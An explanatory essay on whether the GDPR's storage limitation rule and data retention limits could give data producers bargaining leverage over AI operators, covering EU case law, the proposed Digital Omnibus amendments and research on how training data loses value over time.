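# Data retention limits as leverage over AI operators: the GDPR's storage limitation rule and deletion from trained models

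## The argument that retention limits give people leverage

A data retention limit sets how long an organisation may keep a record before it must delete the record or remove whatever identifies a person. The main limit in the European Union is Article 5(1)(e) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. The law aims to protect the people whom the records describe, but some researchers have suggested that such limits could also shift economic power. If data had to expire, technology companies would have to keep coming back to the people who produce it, and those people could ask for something in return.

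The argument that retention limits could give people leverage comes from *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023), by Li, Vincent and two other computing researchers at American universities. They make it in two short paragraphs near the end, under the heading "Shelf Life". Shelf life is how long data stays useful to an operator, the company that builds or runs a data-dependent system, before it has to collect more. A system that estimates traffic needs new data constantly, while some image-recognition models can still learn from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that is years old. Li and colleagues argue that data without an expiry date probably weakens the people who produced it, because deleting expired data is very difficult in practice. They propose policies that limit how long companies can use certain records, so that producers gain some leverage over time, and mention the GDPR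 in one sentence as an example.

The reference for that sentence wrongly points to Article 20, which covers data portability, not how long anyone keeps the data. *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains it as a right to obtain one's data and move it to another company. The error is harmless because the rule that Li and colleagues describe does exist, in Article 5(1)(e). Two other points matter more. Li and colleagues propose a limit on *using* records, while the GDPR limits *keeping* them in identifiable form, so a company might comply with the GDPR while still profiting from what it learned. And if expired data is hard to delete in practice, as they argue, a law that orders its deletion runs into the same difficulty.

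The passage also leaves out most of the argument's steps, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to supply them. Shelf life is not one of the six dimensions along which the paper describes data production. It appears in the discussion, among matters that Li and colleagues leave to future work because studying them would require knowledge of companies' undisclosed practices. The same four researchers summarised the paper for a general audience in *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (2023), where they recommended more transparency, channels for feedback and a fairer split of revenue, but did not mention retention limits.

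### What operators do with data

Li and colleagues define "data labour" as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The activity must create or improve data, and the data must help someone generate capital. Labelling images for pay counts, as does clicking on a search result or posting an article that a company later scrapes to train a language model. Many people do this work without knowing it. A data producer is anyone whose activity generates data that a technology company uses.

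The data can end up in a log, a dataset or a model's weights, and deletion means something different in each.

A log is a running record of what users did, such as who searched for what, when, and which result they opened. Entries usually include a date and an account or device number, so an engineer can find and delete one person's entries.

A dataset is a collection of data that someone has assembled for a purpose such as training. Its contents may come from logs, the open web or paid workers. Other organizations may hold copies of a dataset. Li and colleagues give the example of Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Users can ask for their posts to be removed, but the request is unlikely to affect every copy that companies have already downloaded.

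Model weights are the numbers that determine what a model outputs. Before training they are more or less random. During training, the model takes an example from the dataset, such as the first half of a sentence, and predicts what comes next. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of these adjustments, the predictions are good. The operator could then delete every copy of the training data and the model would work just as before. The weights also contain no row for any one person, because each example changed many weights slightly and each weight reflects many examples.

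Operators still have reasons to keep the files. They may want them for the next model, and some services, such as a live traffic map, use recent records directly.

### Whom and what the GDPR covers

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. This definition is broad enough that the European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* lists IP addresses and cookie IDs alongside names and home addresses. "Processing" is also defined broadly and includes storage. The duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, which in the cases discussed here is usually the operator. The law also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each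 member state has an independent regulator, called a supervisory authority, that enforces the rules. These regulators agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

Anonymous data falls outside the law as long as nobody can reverse the anonymisation. An operator can therefore meet a retention limit by cutting the link between the record and the person, without deleting anything.

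Data subjects and data producers overlap but are not always the same people. Someone who appears in a friend's photograph is the subject of a record that the friend produced. Someone who labels a picture of a traffic light has done data labour, but the GDPR gives them no claim over the label if nothing ties it to them. Li and colleagues would like data regulation to also cover behaviour logs and crowdsourced image labels. At least in Europe, existing law already covers logs more than they imply, since the Commission lists cookie IDs as personal data and a log may record them.

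The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the governments of the EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to it, which are part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). But they accepted a new article that would expressly let operators develop and run AI on personal data without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Operators often rely on that ground already, though its use for training is disputed. The amendments are not yet law. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the deal, KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

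### Data leverage and data strikes

The idea that data producers have any power comes from *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. It defines data leverage as the power that derives from "computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". A group exerts this power when what it does with data, or threatens to do, harms an operator's technology or helps a competitor's. The paper describes three ways to do this: feeding the operator bad data (data poisoning), giving good data to a rival (conscious data contribution), and going on a data strike.

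In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete old data. Anyone can withhold data with almost no legal support, for example by not posting reviews or by installing a tracking blocker. To delete data, people need a right to deletion and some assurance that the operator will not keep benefiting from the data. Both tactics also hurt the strikers, because a recommender system with less data about its users gives them worse recommendations.

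Li and colleagues add a distinction, taken from research on empowerment in computing, between "power-to" and "power-over". Power-to is the ability to do something, in this case to stop producing data or to delete what one has produced. Power-over is the ability to make someone else act differently. A user who wipes her search history has exercised power-to, but the search company carries on as before. If so many users wipe their histories that the company changes its privacy terms to win them back, they have power-over. Li and colleagues treat power-to as a precondition of power-over, and hold that users gain power-over only when participation reaches a critical mass.

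A retention limit fits awkwardly into this scheme because it binds the operator whether or not the data producer wants anything deleted, so it gives the producer no new choice. But it could make deletion the default. That may matter a good deal, because people who leave a service often leave their data behind. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of former users of the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

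Under a retention limit, users who stop supplying data also gradually shrink the operator's archive, because their old records expire. Suppose an operator collects records at a steady rate, every user contributes equally, and a tenth of the users strike. With no retention limit, the archive keeps everything the strikers supplied and continues to grow, but 10% more slowly. With a one-year limit, the archive holds twelve months of records when the strike begins. It is 5% smaller after six months and 10% smaller after a year, and it stays that size for as long as the strike lasts. More generally, if a share *p* of users strikes under a retention period of *T* months, then after *t* months the archive has shrunk by *p* × *t*/*T*, until the loss levels off at *p*. This gradual loss is probably why Li and colleagues expect the leverage to build over time. The arithmetic covers only the size of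 the archive, not how much a smaller archive hurts the operator.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument that retention limits give people bargaining power needs all of the following.

1. *The law makes operators give up data after a time.* The GDPR has a rule to this effect but no timetable. The Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* explains that the regulation does not lay down specific retention periods for different types of data. The period depends on the purpose, and the operator is the one who decides the purpose. An operator that describes its purpose broadly, or anonymises its records when the time comes, may never reach a date on which it has to part with anything it values.

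2. *Losing the data costs the operator something.* It may cost very little. Vincent and colleagues point to diminishing returns: a model that has learned from an enormous amount of data gains little from more of it, and so loses little when some goes. To a company with billions of users, they concede, a small strike may simply not matter. There is also a question of which data a limit would touch. Where records go stale within days, the operator needs a fresh supply anyway, and a law that removes last year's records takes away nothing it wanted. A retention limit adds leverage only where data would have stayed useful past its legal date.

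3. *Expiry reaches the model as well as the files.* An operator could delete every file on time and keep the weights that it trained on them, which Vincent and colleagues call "data laundering". Whether the GDPR stands in the way depends on whether the model itself counts as personal data. The EDPB's answer, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* summarises it, is that a model is anonymous if the operator can show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or of its outputs relating to the people in the training data, is insignificant. No retention period applies to a model that passes. The argument could survive this in a weaker form, since the next model would still have to make do with whatever files were left.

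4. *Someone enforces the limit.* Article 5(2) of the GDPR obliges the operator to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which helps only if somebody asks. Data producers are badly placed to check. They cannot look inside an operator's systems to see whether a three-year-old record is gone, so the job falls to the supervisory authorities. Operators also have other legal duties, and some of these may require them to keep records for longer.

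5. *People can act together, so that the operator's need for fresh data becomes bargaining power.* If other users go on supplying the data and ask for nothing, the operator's need for it gives no one a hold over the company. Li and colleagues expect that people whose data is easy to replace will need larger groups, as simulated data strikes also suggest, and that people who produce data alone, by using a search engine for instance, lack the shared identity that helps workers organise. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a comparison with labour rights, which took decades of collective action to win, and notes that some companies now just rewrite their terms of service to force consent to training. Even the research on coordinated data campaigns has dealt almost entirely with a single group acting alone, according to *A Statistical Framework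 for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026). Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want producers to bargain as a bloc and still see serious obstacles. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero, and producers who join forces to hold the price up may fear prosecution under antitrust law.

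## What the GDPR's storage limitation rule requires

The first premise of the leverage argument is that the law makes operators give up data after a time. In the EU, this depends mainly on the GDPR's storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), which leaves each operator to work out a retention period from the purpose of the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled against companies that kept or used data for too long, but its main cases on this did not concern model training.

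### The wording of Article 5(1)(e)

The storage limitation rule lets an operator keep personal data "in a form which permits identification" for "no longer than is necessary" for the operator's purposes in processing it. The rule allows longer storage for archiving, research and statistics.

Anonymising records satisfies the rule, but removing names is rarely enough. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), which summarises guidelines that the EDPB adopted in July 2026, data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person from it. A search log with random numbers in place of names would probably fail this test, because each person's searches are still grouped under one number and people search for their own street and surname. A count of how many people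 searched for flu symptoms in March would normally pass, but it would be of little use for training a model. An operator can therefore lose nearly as much by anonymising data properly as by deleting it.

The same phrase also applies before the retention period ends. PANELFIT's *Defining data storage policies*, part of a set of guidelines from an EU-funded project, advises AI developers to stop identifying people as soon as the work no longer requires it. For example, a developer might need a conversation for a year but the account number attached to it for only a day.

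"Necessary" is a stricter standard than "useful". Recital 39, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, calls for a storage period at "a strict minimum". According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, operators may not keep data in reserve for unspecified future purposes. This is awkward for AI developers, who often cannot tell which old data a future model will need. They could get around this restriction by specifying the future purpose now.

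The same piece of data can have a different retention period for each purpose. A shop needs a customer's address for the few days until the parcel arrives, but it may need the invoice showing that address for years for its tax records. Article 5(1)(b) requires the purpose to be specified, explicit and legitimate, but the operator still chooses it, and the period for a purpose such as "to improve our services" may never end.

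A record's age does not by itself determine whether an operator must delete it. An operator could lawfully keep a twenty-year-old photograph and be overdue in deleting last week's location data.

The exception for archiving, research and statistics applies only where an operator processes the data "solely" for those purposes. Article 89 requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and requires researchers to do without identifiable data where they can. Corporate laboratories can qualify, because recital 159 calls for a broad reading of "research" that includes privately funded work. But a company that uses one dataset both for published research and to train a product it sells is not, on a plain reading, processing it solely for research. PANELFIT quotes the view that lawmakers wanted to guard against the use of research "as a pretext for longer storage" for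 private ends.

An operator might argue instead that training is statistical processing, since it turns many records into weights that describe no single record. But recital 162 describes statistical results as aggregate data not used for decisions about particular people. A recommender fits that description badly because it picks films for a particular person. A language model fits somewhat better, though its operator would still have trouble showing that it processes the data solely for statistical purposes.

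### The duties around the rule

Under Recital 39, controllers should set time limits for erasure or periodic review. Helbing notes that controllers with large holdings do not have to consider records one by one. They can use standard review periods, or a plan that sets an erasure date for each category of data. A video service might delete all search logs at thirteen months and review viewing histories every two years.

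Operators also have to disclose how long they will keep personal data. Article 13 applies when they collect data from the person, and Article 14 when they get it elsewhere, for example by scraping websites. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Under all three, an operator that cannot give a period may instead give the criteria for setting one. Under the EU regulators' 2017 guidelines on transparency, an operator may not simply state that it will keep data for as long as its legitimate purposes require. A stated period matters to anyone planning a data strike, because strikers can count on their old records expiring only if the operator has committed to a date.

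Article 17(1)(a) gives people the right to have their data erased once the operator no longer needs it for its purposes. The operator has to erase the data at that point anyway, so the right mainly lets people insist that it does so. They are in a weak position, because the operator can reply that it still needs the data and they cannot see enough of its business to argue. However, Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the operator.

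Storage limitation is easy to confuse with several neighbouring rules. For a video streaming service, they divide up roughly like this:

| Rule | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | How much data the service may process | It records what people watch, but not their phone contacts |
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | What the service may do with the data | It does not sell viewing histories to an insurer |
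| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | How long the service may keep data in identifiable form | It deletes or anonymises old viewing records |
| Right to erasure, Article 17 | When a person can demand deletion | It deletes a former customer's history at her request |
| Retention laws | How long the service must keep data | It keeps invoices for the tax authority |

Retention laws, unlike storage limitation, require companies to keep data. The EU's first Data Retention Directive, from 2006, made communications companies keep data for investigating serious crime. The CJEU struck the directive down in 2014 because such mass, indiscriminate retention was disproportionate (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Where a retention law does apply, it gives the operator a reason to keep the record but does not permit the operator to train on it.

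### Limits on storage and limits on use

A storage limit also ends some uses, since an operator cannot use a record it has deleted. It is weaker than the limit on *use* that Li and colleagues proposed because it does not cover what the operator has already made from the record. Suppose a company collects a conversation in January 2026, gives itself a year to keep it, and trains a model on it in December. The company deletes the conversation on time and runs the model until the end of 2029. It has complied with its storage limit and still gets three more years of value from the data. If a one-year limit on use extended to products built from data, the company would have to retire the model in January 2027 or retrain it without the conversation. The GDPR could have that effect only if the weights themselves counted as personal data, which lawyers dispute.

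A limit on use could also be milder than a limit on storage, because a company could keep an old record for its accounts, or for the user to look at, without training on it. Purpose limitation already restricts use in this way, but it has no time element. If training is a permitted purpose at the start, purpose limitation alone does not forbid it later.

### Three cases at the Court of Justice

In 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a test database while fixing a technical fault and failed to delete the copy. An ethical hacker later accessed the database and alerted the company. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Hungarian regulator found that the database had held identifiable customer data for almost a year and a half without a purpose, and fined Digi. Digi appealed, and a Budapest court asked the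 CJEU to interpret the rules. The CJEU accepted in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (case C-77/21, decided in October 2022) that a company may copy customer data into a new database for testing if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. But under storage limitation, the company may not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs require.

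Every copy therefore has its own retention period. Digi could keep its main customer records while the customers stayed, but it should have deleted the duplicate once its engineers had fixed the fault. By the same logic, a training set that an operator copies from its chat logs needs its own deadline. That deadline is harder to set than the one for Digi's duplicate, because a company may go on developing models for as long as it is in business.

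The second case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Two people whose remaining debts a court had discharged after insolvency wanted SCHUFA to delete its record of the discharge. Germany's public insolvency register keeps this information for six months, but a code of conduct for credit agencies set a three-year period for their own databases, according to a CJEU press release. In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023, joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22), the CJEU ruled that the agency could not keep the data for longer than the public register did and had to delete it after that. According to the law firm CCA Law, the court reasoned that a discharge exists to let someone take part in economic life again, so that person's interests take precedence once the legislature's time limit has passed.

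An article on JD Supra reports that the court found SCHUFA could not rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground for the longer period. The ruling did not rest on Article 5(1)(e). AI operators often rely on the same ground for training. If an individual's interest can outweigh a lender's interest in old data after six months, it might also outweigh a developer's after some longer time. It is hard to say how much longer, because the court took its six months from German insolvency law, and no comparable law covers how long a chat log stays relevant.

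Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, brought the third case (C-446/21) against Meta over its use of his data for targeted advertising, including data from other companies' websites and apps. In *Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for this purpose "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data", according to a press release that DW quotes. The court also called unlimited storage for targeted advertising a disproportionate interference with users' rights. It set no specific time limit and left the final judgment on Meta's conduct to the Austrian Supreme Court, as heise online's *ECJ* notes.

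Storage limitation again played little part in the ruling, which follows from data minimisation, according to *The Data Brief*, a bulletin from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers. Of the three rulings, it comes closest to the time limit on use that Li and colleagues want, because it covers aggregating and analysing data as well as keeping it. It is unclear whether the ruling extends to AI training. Like targeted advertising, training pools large amounts of personal data for a commercial end, which is a reason to treat it the same way. But targeted advertising singles out the person whose data it uses, which training mostly does not do, so a court might find that training interferes less with that person's rights.

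SCHUFA and Schrems support the leverage argument better than the storage limitation rule does by itself. An operator that applies the rule honestly loses only data it no longer needs for its declared purposes, and that loss gives others little leverage over it. But in SCHUFA, lenders would still have liked to know about a two-year-old insolvency, and in Schrems, Meta could presumably still have made money from old browsing data. In both cases the court limited data that was valuable to the company, because the interests of the people concerned weighed more. If retention limits are to deprive operators of valuable data, it will probably be through this kind of balancing.

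### Three kinds of record

When a user asks a chatbot about a rash, the operator needs the text for a few minutes to answer, for longer to show it in the user's chat history, perhaps for some months to detect abuse, and for years if it wants to train on it. Each use must stop when its purpose ends, but the operator can keep the conversation, under suitable restrictions, until the last purpose ends. Training is usually the purpose that lasts longest. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would keep conversations for five years if users allowed training on them and for 30 days if they did not, so allowing training made the retention period about sixty times longer.

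Some chatbots also have a "memory", which stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones. The purpose of this storage has no natural end while the account is open. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that address chatbot memory, and it plans to adopt them in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*).

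If an operator copies a forum post from 2006 into a training set in 2026, the operator's retention period starts in 2026. The post's age can even lighten the operator's duties. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published for consultation in July 2026, describes a developer who collects posts going back twenty years. The EDPB counts the posts' age among the reasons why the developer can publish a general notice instead of informing each person individually.

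The draft recommends deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible and keeping the storage period short. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), time-based limits can also help an operator show that its interest in scraping outweighs people's rights. The advice is hard to apply to individual posts. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on a law firm's blog, objects that the EDPB sets out duties as if operators knew what they had collected, although the EDPB itself accepts that they often do not. An operator that cannot find the personal data in its crawl can still set one deadline for the whole crawl.

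Even then, a deadline does the operator little harm while the post is still online, because it can delete its copy and scrape the post again, provided it still has a lawful ground for doing so. But if the author has taken the post down, the operator may find its deleted copy hard to replace.

A video service records what each subscriber watches and uses the records to recommend more. To find out how long it needs them, it could build one recommender with its full archive and another with only the past year's records, then compare the results. If the recommendations are equally good, the older records are unnecessary for that purpose and the service must delete them. If the one-year recommender does worse, the service has evidence for keeping the older records. A subscriber who returns after two years away might well prefer that the service keep them. If the service also uses the histories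 for targeted advertising, it cannot simply apply the recommender's period to both uses, because the Schrems ruling requires some limit for advertising even if old data still improves the targeting.

Removing names would not be enough to take old viewing data outside the GDPR. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov examined film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They calculated that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates would single out 99% of the subscribers in the dataset, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A service that wants to keep such data outside the GDPR would probably have to reduce it to totals, such as how many people watched a given film after watching another.

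### Whether "improving our models" justifies keeping data indefinitely

A purpose has to be specific, which is the first obstacle for an operator that trains one model after another and claims to need its data for as long as it keeps improving them. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, which the EU's regulators wrote under the law that preceded the GDPR, lists "improving users' experience" and "future research" as purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. "Improving our models" seems similarly vague. The EDPB's 2026 draft is more lenient towards general-purpose models. PPC Land reports that a developer that does not yet know what people will use a model for can refer to the broader objective of the development, such as commercial use or scientific research.

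France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, has given some of the most detailed advice on keeping training data. In its guidance for AI developers, which it began publishing in 2024, it says that nobody may keep personal data indefinitely. Developers should plan a retention period for the development phase and tell people what it is. They should in principle delete the data once they no longer need it for daily work, but the CNIL allows them to keep it for maintaining or improving the product if they select only what they need, store it separately and restrict access. The CNIL also accepts that keeping training data can help with audits and with measuring bias. In February 2025 it added that longer retention may be justified for datasets that required a large scientific and financial investment, some of which have become standards for researchers.

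The CNIL accepts improvement as a reason for keeping data longer, and the industry makes similar points in arguing for a flexible reading of the rule. Anthropic defended its five-year retention period partly by saying that models take a long time to develop, with those on the market in 2025 dating back 18 to 24 months, and that training successive models on similar data makes them behave more consistently. Developers also need the original data to reproduce an old result or find out why a model misbehaves. A strict reading may also put European developers at a disadvantage. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that legal uncertainty over training has hindered AI development in Europe, though it addresses the legal ground for training and not retention.

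These reasons justify different retention periods. A two-year development cycle justifies something like two years, or perhaps four if the next model has to match the last. Testing for bias usually requires a well-chosen sample, not the whole archive. The argument from consistency would apply just as well in year ten as in year two, so accepting it would leave no limit on storage.

Indefinite retention for model improvement is therefore hard to defend, particularly after the Schrems ruling. A long retention period is much easier to defend if the operator explains it in writing, applies it to a reduced dataset and reviews it every year or two. Privacy World predicts that compliance with the EDPB's scraping guidelines will in practice depend mainly on "a defensible record of diligence", and the same may well be true of retention. The operator would eventually have to delete some data, but it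 would largely decide which data and when.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The amendments to the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025 are still under negotiation as of early December 2026. The member states changed their minds about the new article on AI training before agreeing their position. They opposed it in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but had restored it as Article 88bis by October.

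None of the reported changes would alter the wording of Article 5(1)(e). The new article would affect retention only indirectly, by settling that legitimate interest can cover AI training. An operator whose original purpose has ended could then cite training as a new purpose with more confidence. According to KIberblick, it would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, is much more pessimistic. In its statement *AI* (2026), it reads the text as a general permission that would cover even chats and social media posts from decades ago.

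That reading holds only if companies still have the chats. Under storage limitation, they should have deleted them long ago unless they still needed them for some purpose. If noyb is right that operators hold decades of such data, then either they have been ignoring the rule or it permits far more than its wording suggests, and either would weaken the leverage argument.

The member states' text also offers data subjects less than the Commission's did. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission wanted to give people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. That would have suited a data strike, since a large group could have withdrawn its data from training without giving reasons. The member states refer instead to the existing right to object in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases. They would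 require operators to delete sensitive data, such as health records, that they find in a training set. If deletion is technically impossible, operators would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, according to KIberblick.

A less noticed provision, a new Article 25a, could matter more for retention. As KIberblick describes it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, so storage limitation would not apply to that third party. A developer in that position could buy pseudonymised chat logs and keep them indefinitely, even after the seller had deleted the originals. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states want the EDPB to advise on how to apply such techniques consistently, so the practical effect would depend partly on how strict that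 advice was.

The research exception may also come up again. The Commission had proposed a definition of scientific research, and a broad one could have let more companies claim the longer storage period. The member states appeared to have dropped it by March, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The European Parliament has yet to take a position on any of this. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy provisions, by the count in noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and they were still far apart in October, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Negotiations with the member states can't begin until the Parliament settles its position, so the present rules will apply well into 2027.

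## What an operator loses when old data expires

For the leverage argument to work, an operator must also lose something when it deletes old data. How much it loses depends on how quickly the data goes out of date and how much new data comes in. Most results from research on web text, searches and film ratings suggest that old data is worth something, but a good deal less than companies' eagerness to keep it implies.

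### What old data is worth in current data

The most developed theory of how data ages comes from *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2020). It values an old dataset by its "equivalent size", the amount of current data that would train a model equally well. To find this amount, an engineer trains a model on the old data and measures its error on current data, then trains models on increasing amounts of current data until one reaches the same error. If 100 megabytes of old text do as well as 80 megabytes of current text, their equivalent size is 80 megabytes.

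Valavi and colleagues prove that if the world has changed since an operator collected its data, even an unlimited amount of that data is worth only a limited amount of current data. With most other goods that spoil, having more of them makes up for their age. In their example, old apples give less juice than fresh ones, but a juice maker with enough old apples can still fill any number of boxes.

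One of their examples is a phone's auto-complete feature trained on letters from a hundred years ago. It makes some mistakes because it has seen too few letters, and others because people no longer write that way. Adding more letters reduces only the first kind. With infinitely many letters, the feature would predict 1920s prose as well as anyone could but still suggest phrases that nobody uses today. A model trained on enough of today's messages does better because it doesn't make the second kind of mistake.

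To put the same argument in symbols, let *H* be the error that would remain even for a model that knew current text perfectly, since nobody can predict every word. Let *D* be the extra error from having learned the old patterns instead of the current ones. With unlimited old data, a model's error falls to *H* + *D* and no further. With *n* units of current data, the error typically follows *H* + *c* × *n*^(−*b*), where *c* and *b* are positive constants. The two errors are equal when *n* = (*c*/*D*)^(1/*b*). This number is finite whenever *D* is above zero, and no amount of old data can be worth more than that many units of current data.

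An operator's accumulated stock of data therefore matters less than it seems, and the flow, or the rate at which new data arrives, matters more. Valavi and colleagues show that deleting the oldest records can improve a model. Deleting a third of the records, for example, helps if the remaining ones are on average more than one and a half times as useful as those in the whole collection. They also show that age matters more as a dataset grows. A model trained on a very small dataset is poor however recent the data, while a model trained on a very large one is limited mainly by the data's age. They therefore advise companies to build up a stock while they are small and to rely increasingly on the flow as they grow.

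This only partly supports the leverage argument. A large operator that depends on a flow of new data is exposed to people who stop supplying it. But if the operator would gladly delete much of its old data, it loses little when a law orders the deletion. Valavi and colleagues concede that giving old records less weight in training would be better than deleting them, if the operator could work out the right weights. They doubt this is practical, because the best weights keep changing as the dataset grows. An operator that managed it would have a reason to keep its old data, and would lose something when a retention limit took effect.

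### How fast text loses its value

To measure the decline, Valavi and colleagues used posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit from 2006 to 2018. They sorted the text by date, mostly into single months, and trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words from each period. They tested each model on text from the other periods. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were about as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

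The method is imprecise for data that is nearly new, because a tiny difference in error there corresponds to a large difference in equivalent size. Some of the models from 2017 and 2018 came out as worth more than 100% of current data. The estimate of the long-term decline is more trustworthy, because models from different years lost value at about the same rate.

A second paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), repeated the exercise for separate Reddit forums and found very large differences between subjects.

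| Subject of the forum | Years until the text is worth half as much |
|---|---|
| Hockey | 2.8 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| Films | 26.5 |
| Relationships | 66.7 |
| History | 168.9 |

The longest of these half-lives are extrapolations, since the text for this comparison covers only 2012 to 2018. For history, the data show only that the text lost almost no value in six years. The decline is also not always smooth. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value during 2015 and reached its lowest point in February 2016, a few months before the US presidential election. The rate of decline seems to depend heavily on how often something new happens. Text about the NBA, the American basketball league, loses half its value in 3.7 years, and text about the NFL, the American football league, in 6.9. Valavi and colleagues attribute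 the difference partly to the number of games, which was 82 per team each season in the NBA and 16 in the NFL at the time.

How much an operator would lose under a three-year limit therefore depends on what people were talking about. A hockey discussion would have lost half its value by the time the operator deleted it, while conversations about relationships would still be nearly as useful as when people wrote them. The text that an operator would most want to keep also includes some of the most private things people write.

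These models had only 45 million weights, which was tiny even for 2020, and their only task was to predict the next word on Reddit. The theory implies that age should matter more for the far larger datasets operators use now. But operators also want their models to do much more than imitate recent conversation, and old text may work well for some of those tasks.

### Old text in newer language models

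Recent experiments on larger models mostly confirm that text loses value with age, but they don't show that operators should discard it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained models with 411 million weights, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025. The models did worse as the test year got further from the training year, and they had more trouble with later text than with earlier text. Part of the drift came from a change in which sites were archived, rather than in how people write, because Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied the text, began to cover many more sites in 2017.

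Thomas and colleagues also, in effect, tested a five-year retention limit. They trained some models on all web text up to a given date and others on only the last five years of that text, then tested both on text from the following year. The five-year models usually did better on general web text and medical papers, but neither group had a clear advantage on scientific papers from the preprint archive arXiv.

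A limit that improves the operator's models gives it no reason to bargain, so this result seems to weaken the leverage argument. But the study trained its models on a fixed amount of text, about eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the window changed the mix of text and not the quantity. An operator that already trains on everything it can get would lose quantity as well. Thomas and colleagues suggest that developers use less of their data as it ages but keep some from every period, which a strict retention limit would rule out.

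Old text is also useful when an operator updates an existing model. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated such updates with 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024. (A different group proposed the leverage argument.) Models that saw only the newest month at each update gradually got worse at older text. Making half of each update old text countered this. Combined with progressively smaller adjustments to the weights, it did about as well as retraining from scratch every two years, with 62% less computing.

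The old text improved the models on mathematics questions and on NumPy, a long-established programming library, but made them worse on PyTorch, a newer library, and on everyday programming questions, where old answers are often wrong. Li, Armandpour and colleagues mention that old data might expire and need removing, which would be a drawback of their method, but they left this out of their calculations. An operator under a short retention limit would have to update its models without the old text and accept more forgetting.

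An operator can often scrape a public web page again after deleting its copy. In the crawls used by *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), only about 30–40% of the web addresses were new, though the pages at the other addresses may have changed since earlier crawls. Operators can't collect deleted private chats, search logs or viewing histories again in this way. Some old web text may also become harder to replace. Thomas and colleagues found that a detector's estimates of AI-written text in two of their web collections rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If developers come to prize human-written text, an archive from before ChatGPT could become more valuable over time.

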